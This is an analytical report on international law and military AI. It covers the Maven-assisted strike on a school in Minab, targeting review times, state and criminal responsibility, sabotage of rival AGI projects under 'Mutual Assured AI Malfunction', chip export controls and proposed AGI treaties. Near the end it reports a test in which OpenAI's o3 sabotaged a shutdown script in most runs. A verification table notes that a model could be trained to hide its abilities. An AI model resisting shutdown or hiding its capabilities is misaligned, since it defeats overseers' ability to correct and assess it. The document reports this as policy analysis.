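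The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, and that it can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. If engineers could add these checks within seven months, it is harder to argue that adding them before the war was impossible. But the law does not judge a commander by hindsight, and the military may not have realised that it needed the checks.

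AI did not create the outdated record, and human analysts working from the same record could have made the same mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without any AI, killing 290 people. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turns old errors into attacks faster and leaves people less time to notice the errors.

Rivalry with China may also have contributed indirectly to the error. The New York Times reports that the DIA had not made Iran's navy a priority and had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. An agency with limited staff will let some records age, and those about a small Iranian naval base were less urgent than those about the Chinese military. This link is plausible, but it has nothing to do with AGI.

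A target may have been properly verified even if the final approval was quick. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a multi-stage process in which people narrow down the candidates by military, legal and other criteria. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target may be approving the result of days of work. The danger is that each person assumes someone else has checked the target, as seems to have happened when Central Command staff relied on Maven and Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the data.

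### How many minutes each target gets

The time available for checking depends on the number of reviewers, the hours they work and the number of targets:

minutes per target = (reviewers × hours × 60) / targets

Twenty reviewers each working ten hours a day would have 12,000 minutes in total. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, relays a Washington Post report that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 5,000. Woodcock and Dorsey mention a Pentagon ambition to process up to 1,000 an hour, or 24,000 a day.

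| Proposed targets a day | Time for each target | Time if two people must check each one | Reviewers needed for a 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 5 |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 50 |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 1 minute 12 seconds | 250 |
| 24,000 | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 1,200 |

For comparison, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 50 to 100 hours per target. Sankar was advertising how much labour his company's product saves, and some of those hours must have gone on clerical work that software can do safely, but analysts would have spent others checking photographs to see whether a building still matched its description in the file.

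When reviewers have more targets to check and less time, the number of errors they miss can grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose that 1% of the records are wrong. With 100 targets a day, one is wrong, and careful reviewers who catch 90% of errors miss one every ten days. With 5,000 targets a day, 50 are wrong, and hurried reviewers who catch only half miss 25 every day. The number of targets has grown 50 times, and the number of missed errors 250 times.

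Reviewers in the Iran war were probably under less time pressure than Maven's capacity suggests. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that Central Command had struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April. At that rate, about 320 a day, the 20 hypothetical reviewers would have had about 38 minutes for each target. Planners had also prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many reviewers there were or how long they spent on each target.

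Commanders can also allot more review time to some targets than to others. If 900 of 1,000 targets are far from any civilians and need only four minutes each, reviewers have 84 minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing which targets are close to civilians. The database listed the school in Minab as part of a base, so such a system could have grouped it with the targets far from civilians.

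The law sets no minimum time for checking a target, but it doesn't excuse a shortage of time that the attacker created. If checking takes longer than the plan allows, a commander can usually add reviewers or strike fewer targets. The need for speed can be a good military reason for checking less, for example when the enemy is about to fire. The value of speed was less clear in Iran. O'Connor reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If faster strikes bring little advantage, it is feasible to slow down and check more.

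Drones in Ukraine raise a different timing problem. A pilot may correctly identify a soldier just before jamming cuts the link, and the soldier may then try to surrender. The pilot should call off the attack but can no longer see or stop the drone. A gap of a few seconds is much like the flight time of an artillery shell, but the comparison weakens the longer a drone can search or chase by itself.

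### Proportionality cannot be left to a score

Proportionality applies only if the target is a military objective. If the school in Minab had no military use, no advantage could justify the attack on it, however few people were inside.

In October 2023, Israel dropped several 2,000-pound bombs on the Jabalia refugee camp in Gaza in an attempt to kill a senior Hamas commander. The strike killed at least 126 people, 68 of them children, according to Common Dreams, which describes it as AI-aided. Even if software correctly located the commander, people still had to decide whether killing him justified the expected deaths.

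AI can help with the factual half of the judgement, for example by estimating how many people are in a building at a given hour or finding a smaller bomb that would be sufficient. Supporters argue that AI will make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law, as Assaad and Dorsey report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025). That is plausible if armies use the time they save to protect civilians. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that reduce such harm and so don't get them. Bloomberg found that civilian harm specialists had not assessed the site in Minab, partly because of staff cuts.

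The other half of the judgement is about value, and no data can show how many civilian lives a commander's death is worth. Rudaw cites a report that Maven can apply automated legal reasoning to the grounds for a strike. A program could help by reminding an officer of a rule or detecting a missing estimate. But if it indicates that a strike is lawful, a busy officer may accept that answer without making the judgement the law requires.

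Officers usually assess proportionality one attack at a time. If 1,000 strikes are each expected to kill two civilians and each has enough military value, all may be lawful, even though together they are expected to kill 2,000 civilians. A faster campaign can therefore cause much more harm without breaking the rule more often.

### Why the state remains responsible

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they use software to do it. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Additional Protocol I repeats the rule for its members, including China. The rule covers soldiers who disobey orders as well as those who follow them. If an army relies on a faulty program, the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the supplier.

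There is also no need to prove that a particular officer meant to break the law. It is enough that the state's forces broke a rule that bound them, for example by failing to take feasible precautions. What different officials knew can also be combined more easily than in a criminal trial. For instance, the American government had information about the school in 2019, even if the officer who approved the strike had never seen it.

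Obtaining compensation is much harder than establishing responsibility. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ over the *Vincennes*, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. Iran brought that case under treaties on civil aviation, which do not cover an attack on a school. The United States has also ended the 1955 friendship treaty that Iran used in other cases against it, so Iran would need another basis for the court to hear a case about Minab.

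Holding an attacker publicly responsible also depends on facts that the attacker controls. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The closest thing to an official admission came in May, when Cooper testified that the strike "correlated" with an American attack. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that senior officials planned to delay publishing the inquiry until after the November elections.

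### Why individual guilt is harder to prove

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind. The 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who hits a school believing it is a naval base has not intentionally attacked a school.

Some courts have set a lower standard. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence was not. A reckless officer knows of a serious risk and accepts it, while a negligent one should have known but did not.

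Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission on Iran found American forces had acted recklessly before the strike. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, but it did not need to show that the attackers knew the building was a school. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would need for a conviction.

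AI makes knowledge harder to prove because it spreads information among more people. In Minab, the analyst who knew about the school did not plan the attack. The officers who used Maven may have thought it checked for old data, and the engineers who knew it did not may not have known which buildings were on the list. The commander saw a recommendation that had apparently passed several checks. Each person could have made a serious mistake without the knowledge a court would require.

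Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them. Because software cannot commit a crime, this rule applies only when a human subordinate has committed one, so it does not close the gap in criminal responsibility.

This problem is older than AI. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but said there had been no war crime, because none of them had known the building was a hospital. Armies can also punish negligence under their own military law. Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to publish its findings on Minab, discipline or prosecute those responsible, and reform its procedures.

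Since Minab, commanders know that Maven can receive outdated records and recommend a civilian building as a target. This may make ignorance a weaker defence in future, because an officer who ignored the risk would look more reckless than one who had never heard of it. However, the ICC probably could not try the case, since neither the United States nor China has joined it and both can veto any Security Council referral.

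### Whether the law needs new rules

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that it already covers every stage of the Minab attack, from verifying the target to calling off the strike. On this view, the remedy would be better data, more reviewers and an honest inquiry. Officials say that humans decided to carry out the attack, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says that a binding framework is unlikely in the short term but that armed forces have their own reasons to develop rules. For example, an army that hits the wrong building wastes missiles and loses support.

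This argument is convincing about what the law requires, but less so about whether armies will comply. Words such as "feasible" and "reasonable" take some of their meaning from what careful commanders normally do. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if rapid, AI-assisted targeting becomes normal, lawyers will judge commanders by that pace. A two-minute check could then seem reasonable because everyone else takes two minutes. Competition would make this worse if each army feared that its rivals checked even less.

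The ICRC therefore wants more specific binding rules. With clear limits, engineers would know before a war what to build, while the general rules leave most decisions to commanders during one. Specific rules would also make breaches easier to recognise. The best argument for them is that individual guilt is so difficult to establish afterwards. It is hard to prove that an officer used too little judgement, but easier to show that a machine selected and attacked a person, if the law forbids that.

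The ICRC's treaty proposal also has a large gap, because it covers autonomous weapons but not most decision-support systems. A rule for Maven would need to be different. It could, for example, prohibit attacks on a building unless a person has checked its use within the past 90 days, and require the software to record who checked. Governments could adopt such a rule in their own military orders without waiting for a treaty. A fixed period would be crude, since some buildings change use in a week and some bunkers never do, but an investigator could tell whether the army had followed it.

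A more sweeping view is that military AI operates in a legal vacuum. It may seem that way to the families in Minab, because no court enforces the law. Supporters of this view can cite the gaps in attribution, accountability and verification that Khalymon and Tyshchuk identify. Their best evidence is that the United States has not had to publish its inquiry, no international inspector can examine Maven, and nobody may ever stand trial for 157 deaths.

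Existing law still applies despite these gaps, and the UN mission was able to use it to assess the strike without a treaty on AI. Attribution was not the main difficulty, because the missiles were evidence that the United States had carried out the strike. In cases that no treaty covers, the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about how much it adds. Buchan treats it as a guide to interpreting other rules and doubts that it can ban a weapon by itself.

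Calling this a legal vacuum could also do harm, because a government accused of a breach could reply that no rules existed. Existing law applies, but states have not agreed how much checking a software-generated target needs, when a retrained model needs a new legal review, or what records an army must keep. They rarely publish their reviews or investigations, and the courts that could enforce the law often lack jurisdiction.

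There is little evidence that a race for AGI caused these problems. Secret reviews and weak courts existed long before the race. The pace of the attack on Iran had more to do with American plans for that war than with Chinese AI, and Iran could not have matched that pace. The race could still make these problems more dangerous by bringing untested models into use sooner, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models shows how that could happen.

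## The law on stopping or limiting a rival's AGI

No rule of international law forbids a state from building AGI. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ held that the law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted the limit, and no state has accepted one on AGI. A government that fears a rival's AGI could sabotage the project, withhold the chips the project needs, or negotiate a limit that binds both countries. Sabotage raises the hardest legal questions because it could mean using force in peacetime.

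### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument for sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. The three argue that no great power would wait while a rival built a superintelligence that could dominate it. Each would threaten to disable the other's project, and the risk of losing its own would deter each from a reckless bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

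The sabotage would escalate from espionage to covert interference with training runs. A state could then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally strike them with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. To make the arrangement more stable, they want rivals to explain in advance what would provoke each step, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

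Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that MAIM relies on pre-emption, while nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. This makes MAIM much harder to reconcile with the UN Charter, which forbids threats of force as well as its use. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Self-defence might justify the retaliation that a nuclear power threatens, but under MAIM a state would threaten to strike first at a rival that had attacked nobody.

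### When sabotage counts as force

The Charter does not define force, and it was written before computer networks existed. To decide whether a cyber operation counts as force, most lawyers now compare its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. An operation that shut off a data centre's cooling until the chips burned would have much the same effect as a small bomb, but one that only set a training run back by a week would not.

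Only an "armed attack" gives the victim a right to use force in self-defence. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, but the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force is enough. If Chinese hackers destroyed the transformers at one American data centre, the ICJ's test might not allow a military response, but Washington would probably claim a right to one.

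| Action against an AGI project | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a laboratory's research files | No | No |
| Corrupting training data | Probably not | No |
| Destroying chips or power equipment through a network | Probably | Only if the damage is grave enough, on the ICJ's test |
| Firing missiles at a data centre | Yes | Almost certainly |

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American law professors, examine the second of these actions in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They conclude that if the United States poisoned China's AI training data, this would probably not count as a use of force. Few governments have said which cyber operations they would consider a use of force. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was one, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. Victims also often avoid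 accusing anyone. The National (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates' cybersecurity council revealed a campaign of attacks in August 2026 and named the sectors under attack but not the attacker.

Sabotage that does not amount to a use of force can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say that whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended result. An operation that quietly makes a Chinese model less accurate may not be coercive, but one meant to dictate China's policy may be. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because deterrence works only if the rival knows what it must stop doing, and a government that announced the purpose of its sabotage would be supplying evidence of coercion.

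Some states, including France, also hold that causing harmful effects in another country's computer systems breaches its sovereignty, even without coercion. Britain denies that such a separate rule exists. Corn and Jensen's conclusion that carefully designed sabotage could be lawful therefore depends partly on which governments are right about sovereignty.

If the two countries were already at war, humanitarian law would determine whether a data centre was a lawful target. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a data centre serving both civilians and armed forces can be a military objective, though any attack on it would still have to be proportionate. Some banks in the Emirates reported outages after attacks on Amazon's data centres there in early 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

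### Self-defence against a threat that has not arrived

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this to mean that an attack must have begun. Many others, and the United States, accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate.

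AGI does not fit that test well. Corn and Jensen find it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack. A laboratory can train a model for years without anyone ordering an attack, and its owners may only want to sell software.

MAIM's supporters have a stronger case under a looser interpretation. Some lawyers argue that an attack is imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it, even if the attack is months away. A rival's intelligence recursion might present that last chance, if the rival would soon be too strong to stop. But those who accept this interpretation usually require evidence that the rival has decided to attack. The ability to attack is not enough, because if it were, any state could lawfully bomb a neighbour that was rearming.

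Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is coercive and that sabotage would be a proportionate form of self-defence. They suggest that states could treat the pursuit of such dominance as an act of war. This is a political argument, and it would persuade many people if a government announced that it meant to use superintelligence to subjugate its rivals. Under the UN Charter, however, the right of self-defence depends on whether there has been an armed attack, and a plan to become overwhelmingly powerful is not an armed attack.

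A state cannot lawfully take countermeasures against a rival for building AGI, because building AGI does not break international law. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions: the other state must have committed a wrong, and the response must be proportionate and must not involve force. Without the ban on force, a state could use any breach of a trade or fishing agreement as a legal excuse for bombing, which the UN Charter was meant to prevent.

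A state might instead plead necessity, which can excuse an unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. A government could make this plea if it feared that a rival was about to lose control of a superintelligence, a danger that Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to take seriously. But necessity cannot excuse aggression, so at most it might cover sabotage without force, and a court would want strong evidence of the danger.

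### The Osirak precedent

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It told Israel to refrain from any such acts "or threats thereof", recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. All 15 members of the Council voted in favour, including the United States and China.

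Both countries have therefore voted to condemn a preventive strike on technology that could have led to a devastating weapon. An AGI project seems to have an even stronger claim to protection than Osirak did, since more of its uses are civilian. The resolution's wording about threats also counts against MAIM, which depends on making threats.

Osirak is an imperfect precedent for two reasons. First, Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reported that the safeguards were working. No inspector could give such an assurance about an American or Chinese AI laboratory. Second, the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that her government considered the strike unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open the possibility that a strike would be lawful after diplomacy had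 failed.

States have since become less consistent. Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 drew little protest. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and told the Security Council that this was collective self-defence with Israel. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a model for MAIM. They also predict that norms will become more accepting of sabotage as governments come to understand superintelligence.

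That prediction is some of the clearest evidence that fear of AGI itself, rather than of drones or targeting software, could weaken the international ban on the use of force. That ban matters more than any single rule on weapons. So far the pressure on it comes from strategists, and neither the US nor China has publicly claimed a right to attack the other's AI projects.

### Objections to MAIM

Legality aside, MAIM may not work. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, taking China as the saboteur for simplicity. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying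 these (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold, so the plan would probably fail even though each step is more likely than not. These figures are one researcher's judgements.

Observing a rival's progress is a weak point of MAIM. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race, not to MAIM. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other even without MAIM, and that agreed warnings would make this less chaotic.

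Other critics say MAIM lacks a clear red line, since AI improves gradually and a developer can automate its research a little at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no state has tested that limit. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because attacking a power grid is a deliberate hostile act, while a company may cross a vague line in AI research without noticing.

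David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the punishment is too mild. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or refuses and suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would still slow the project down and force its owner to spend heavily on protection. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, because they are probably only months apart. The reply is that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

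Some strategists would rather make attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. A state that protects its own data centres breaks no international rule, which is a large advantage over MAIM. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as an escalation.

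*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if sabotage were easy, fear of it might hold back AI development everywhere without any treaty, but a state could still build a dangerous system before its rivals reacted.

### Why export controls moved to smaller groups

Withholding chips is legally much safer than sabotage, since states are generally free to decide what they sell. The main international forum for such decisions is the Wassenaar Arrangement. Thirty-three states founded it in 1996, and it now has 42 members. Under this non-binding arrangement, members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and each government then decides for itself whether to license a sale.

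The Wassenaar Arrangement is poorly suited to a contest with China. Its members add items to the control lists by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia had a strong reason to block controls on technology that its own forces needed. China is not a member, so it has no veto and no commitments under the arrangement. The founding documents also say that the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states, and the American chip controls are directed against China.

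Washington therefore acted alone in October 2022 and then brought in the few governments whose companies mattered most. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, introduced their own restrictions in 2023. In September 2024 the Commerce Department restricted quantum computers and other advanced technology, but exempted many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Small groups can act quickly and don't need Russia's agreement, but they lack common rules. The United States has also claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology, a claim other governments often resent.

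### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the core treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids members from restricting exports or discriminating between one another. The chip controls do both. Their defence is Article XXI, the security exception, which lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and other supplies for a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

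The United States maintains that each state is the sole judge of whether the security exception applies. WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel held that a state may largely judge what measures are necessary, but that the panel decides whether an emergency exists. It ruled for Russia because the conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency. In December 2022, panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. Another panel that month rejected the same defence of a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong, finding that relations had not deteriorated to the point of an emergency.

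China filed its own complaint about the chip controls in the same month. The United States could argue that the chips indirectly supply the PLA, and the studies of Chinese military tenders would support that argument. The argument is weaker for chips that go to a retailer. Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue also makes it harder to argue that withholding such chips is essential to security.

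A final ruling is unlikely because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A state that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. China benefits too, because its restrictions on mineral exports depend on the same exception. Trade law therefore places little practical limit on either country's controls.

### Proposals for a treaty on AGI

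Unlike an export control, a treaty could make it unlawful to build AGI. Campaigners and researchers have produced several proposals, but no government has adopted one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, proposed a conditional treaty, under which states would stop risky training only once AI came close to escaping human control. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Some 68,000 people had signed it by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026).

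The most detailed draft agreement comes from MIRI, which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's executive council.

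The draft measures training by the number of calculations, or operations, it takes. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs of more than 10²². The upper limit is low enough to rule out training another model like DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised AI for uses such as drug discovery or self-driving cars.

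Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, in one place. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would need much more time or many more chips to break the ban.

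The draft also relies on force as a last resort, citing the right of self-defence in Article XII for "Protective Actions" against a dangerous project. A treaty cannot create that right, because it binds only its members and the UN Charter overrides conflicting agreements. The lawful way to use force against a country that refused to join would be through the Security Council, which can also impose duties on every state. In 2004, for example, it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The United States and China could propose a similar resolution on superintelligence, but Russia, France or Britain could veto it.

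A treaty would change the law on sabotage. A member that secretly trained a forbidden model would be breaching the treaty, so the other members could take countermeasures, perhaps including cyber operations that did not amount to force.

Scher and colleagues admit that there is currently no political will for their agreement. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) observes that most governments outside the European Union have been wary even of domestic AI laws, for fear of losing a competitive advantage. An American president would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify such a treaty.

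### What inspectors could count

Limits are only as good as the things they measure, and each option has a weakness:

| What is limited | How inspectors could check | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, electricity use and site visits | Smuggle chips or hide old ones |
| Size of training runs | Monitoring at registered data centres | Train more efficiently, or on hidden chips |
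| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers and auditors in laboratories | Use a small secret team |
| Capability | Tests of finished models | Withhold a model, or train it to hide its abilities |

People fear what AI can do, but capability is the hardest thing to limit in advance. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that tests can reveal the danger only after the model exists. They therefore start with chips, which are easier to trace. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies, power records and surprise inspections to find old ones.

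Counting chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 243 times as many. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

The restrictions on research are the most controversial part of the proposed treaty. The proposal estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and watch where they work. It cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. American courts have not settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the US government tried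 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide it. Courts could strike down a ban on publishing AI research even if the Senate had approved the treaty, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

### Would China sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all such plans. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from any agreement that slowed the leader.

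They add that inspectors could not check compliance, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any visible change. They cite Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, which helped some countries move towards nuclear weapons. They argue that Washington should instead move as fast as possible and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea everything from chips to cloud services.

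They make a good point about unequal enforcement. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run would take a far greater risk than an American would. But as evidence that China would cheat, they cite its conduct in trade and breaches by Germany and the Soviet Union, not any arms control treaty that China broke. Scher and colleagues do not assume good faith either. They expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they let each one verify compliance for itself.

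Dodge and Hochberg's remedy also depends on tracking chips. They describe chips being smuggled through Singapore and at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These leaks weaken export controls as much as they would weaken a treaty, but a treaty could at least give inspectors the right to enter Chinese data centres, which export controls do not.

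How much cheating would matter depends on its scale. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 12,000 chips, which would be hard but not impossible to hide. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same result would take about 430 chips after three years, which an inspector could easily miss. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore more likely to be right about a treaty that limits only chips than about one that also slows research.

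The two sides disagree most deeply about the main danger. If it is Chinese power, a treaty that gives up the American lead is a bad bargain, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give it up. But a faster American programme adds to the danger if the main worry is losing control of a superintelligence. Dodge and Hochberg mention a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, or in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. They treat this as a reason to stop such systems from spreading, but do not explain why developing them as fast as possible would make them safer in American hands.

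### Norms instead of limits

Some specialists expect governments to settle for less than a treaty. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that AGI would be an information technology, like the internet or radio, rather than a weapon that destroys things directly. States have agreed binding treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whose tests or effects other countries can often see. They have only voluntary norms and confidence-building measures for cyber operations, and nothing for automation, which armies have used since the Second World War. She expects states to treat AGI as they have treated cyber operations and automation.

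The pattern is real, but AGI may fit it only partly. Training an advanced model still takes a large data centre, whereas hackers can work from ordinary computers. Dumbacher lists autonomous weapons among the technologies that cause physical damage, but the only agreement she can cite for them is the non-binding Political Declaration, so physical effects do not guarantee a treaty. Norms have also done little to restrain cyberattacks.

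Vaynman and Volpe, writing for Perry World House, propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise without restricting AI development. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. If the cartel worked, it would ease the security dilemma.

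The cartel would not stop anyone from building AGI, and it would depend on armies labelling their systems honestly. It would also have to deal with models such as Claude and Grok, which both civilians and the American armed forces have used. A separate military version on separate hardware would be easier to recognise, but hard to produce within the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models.
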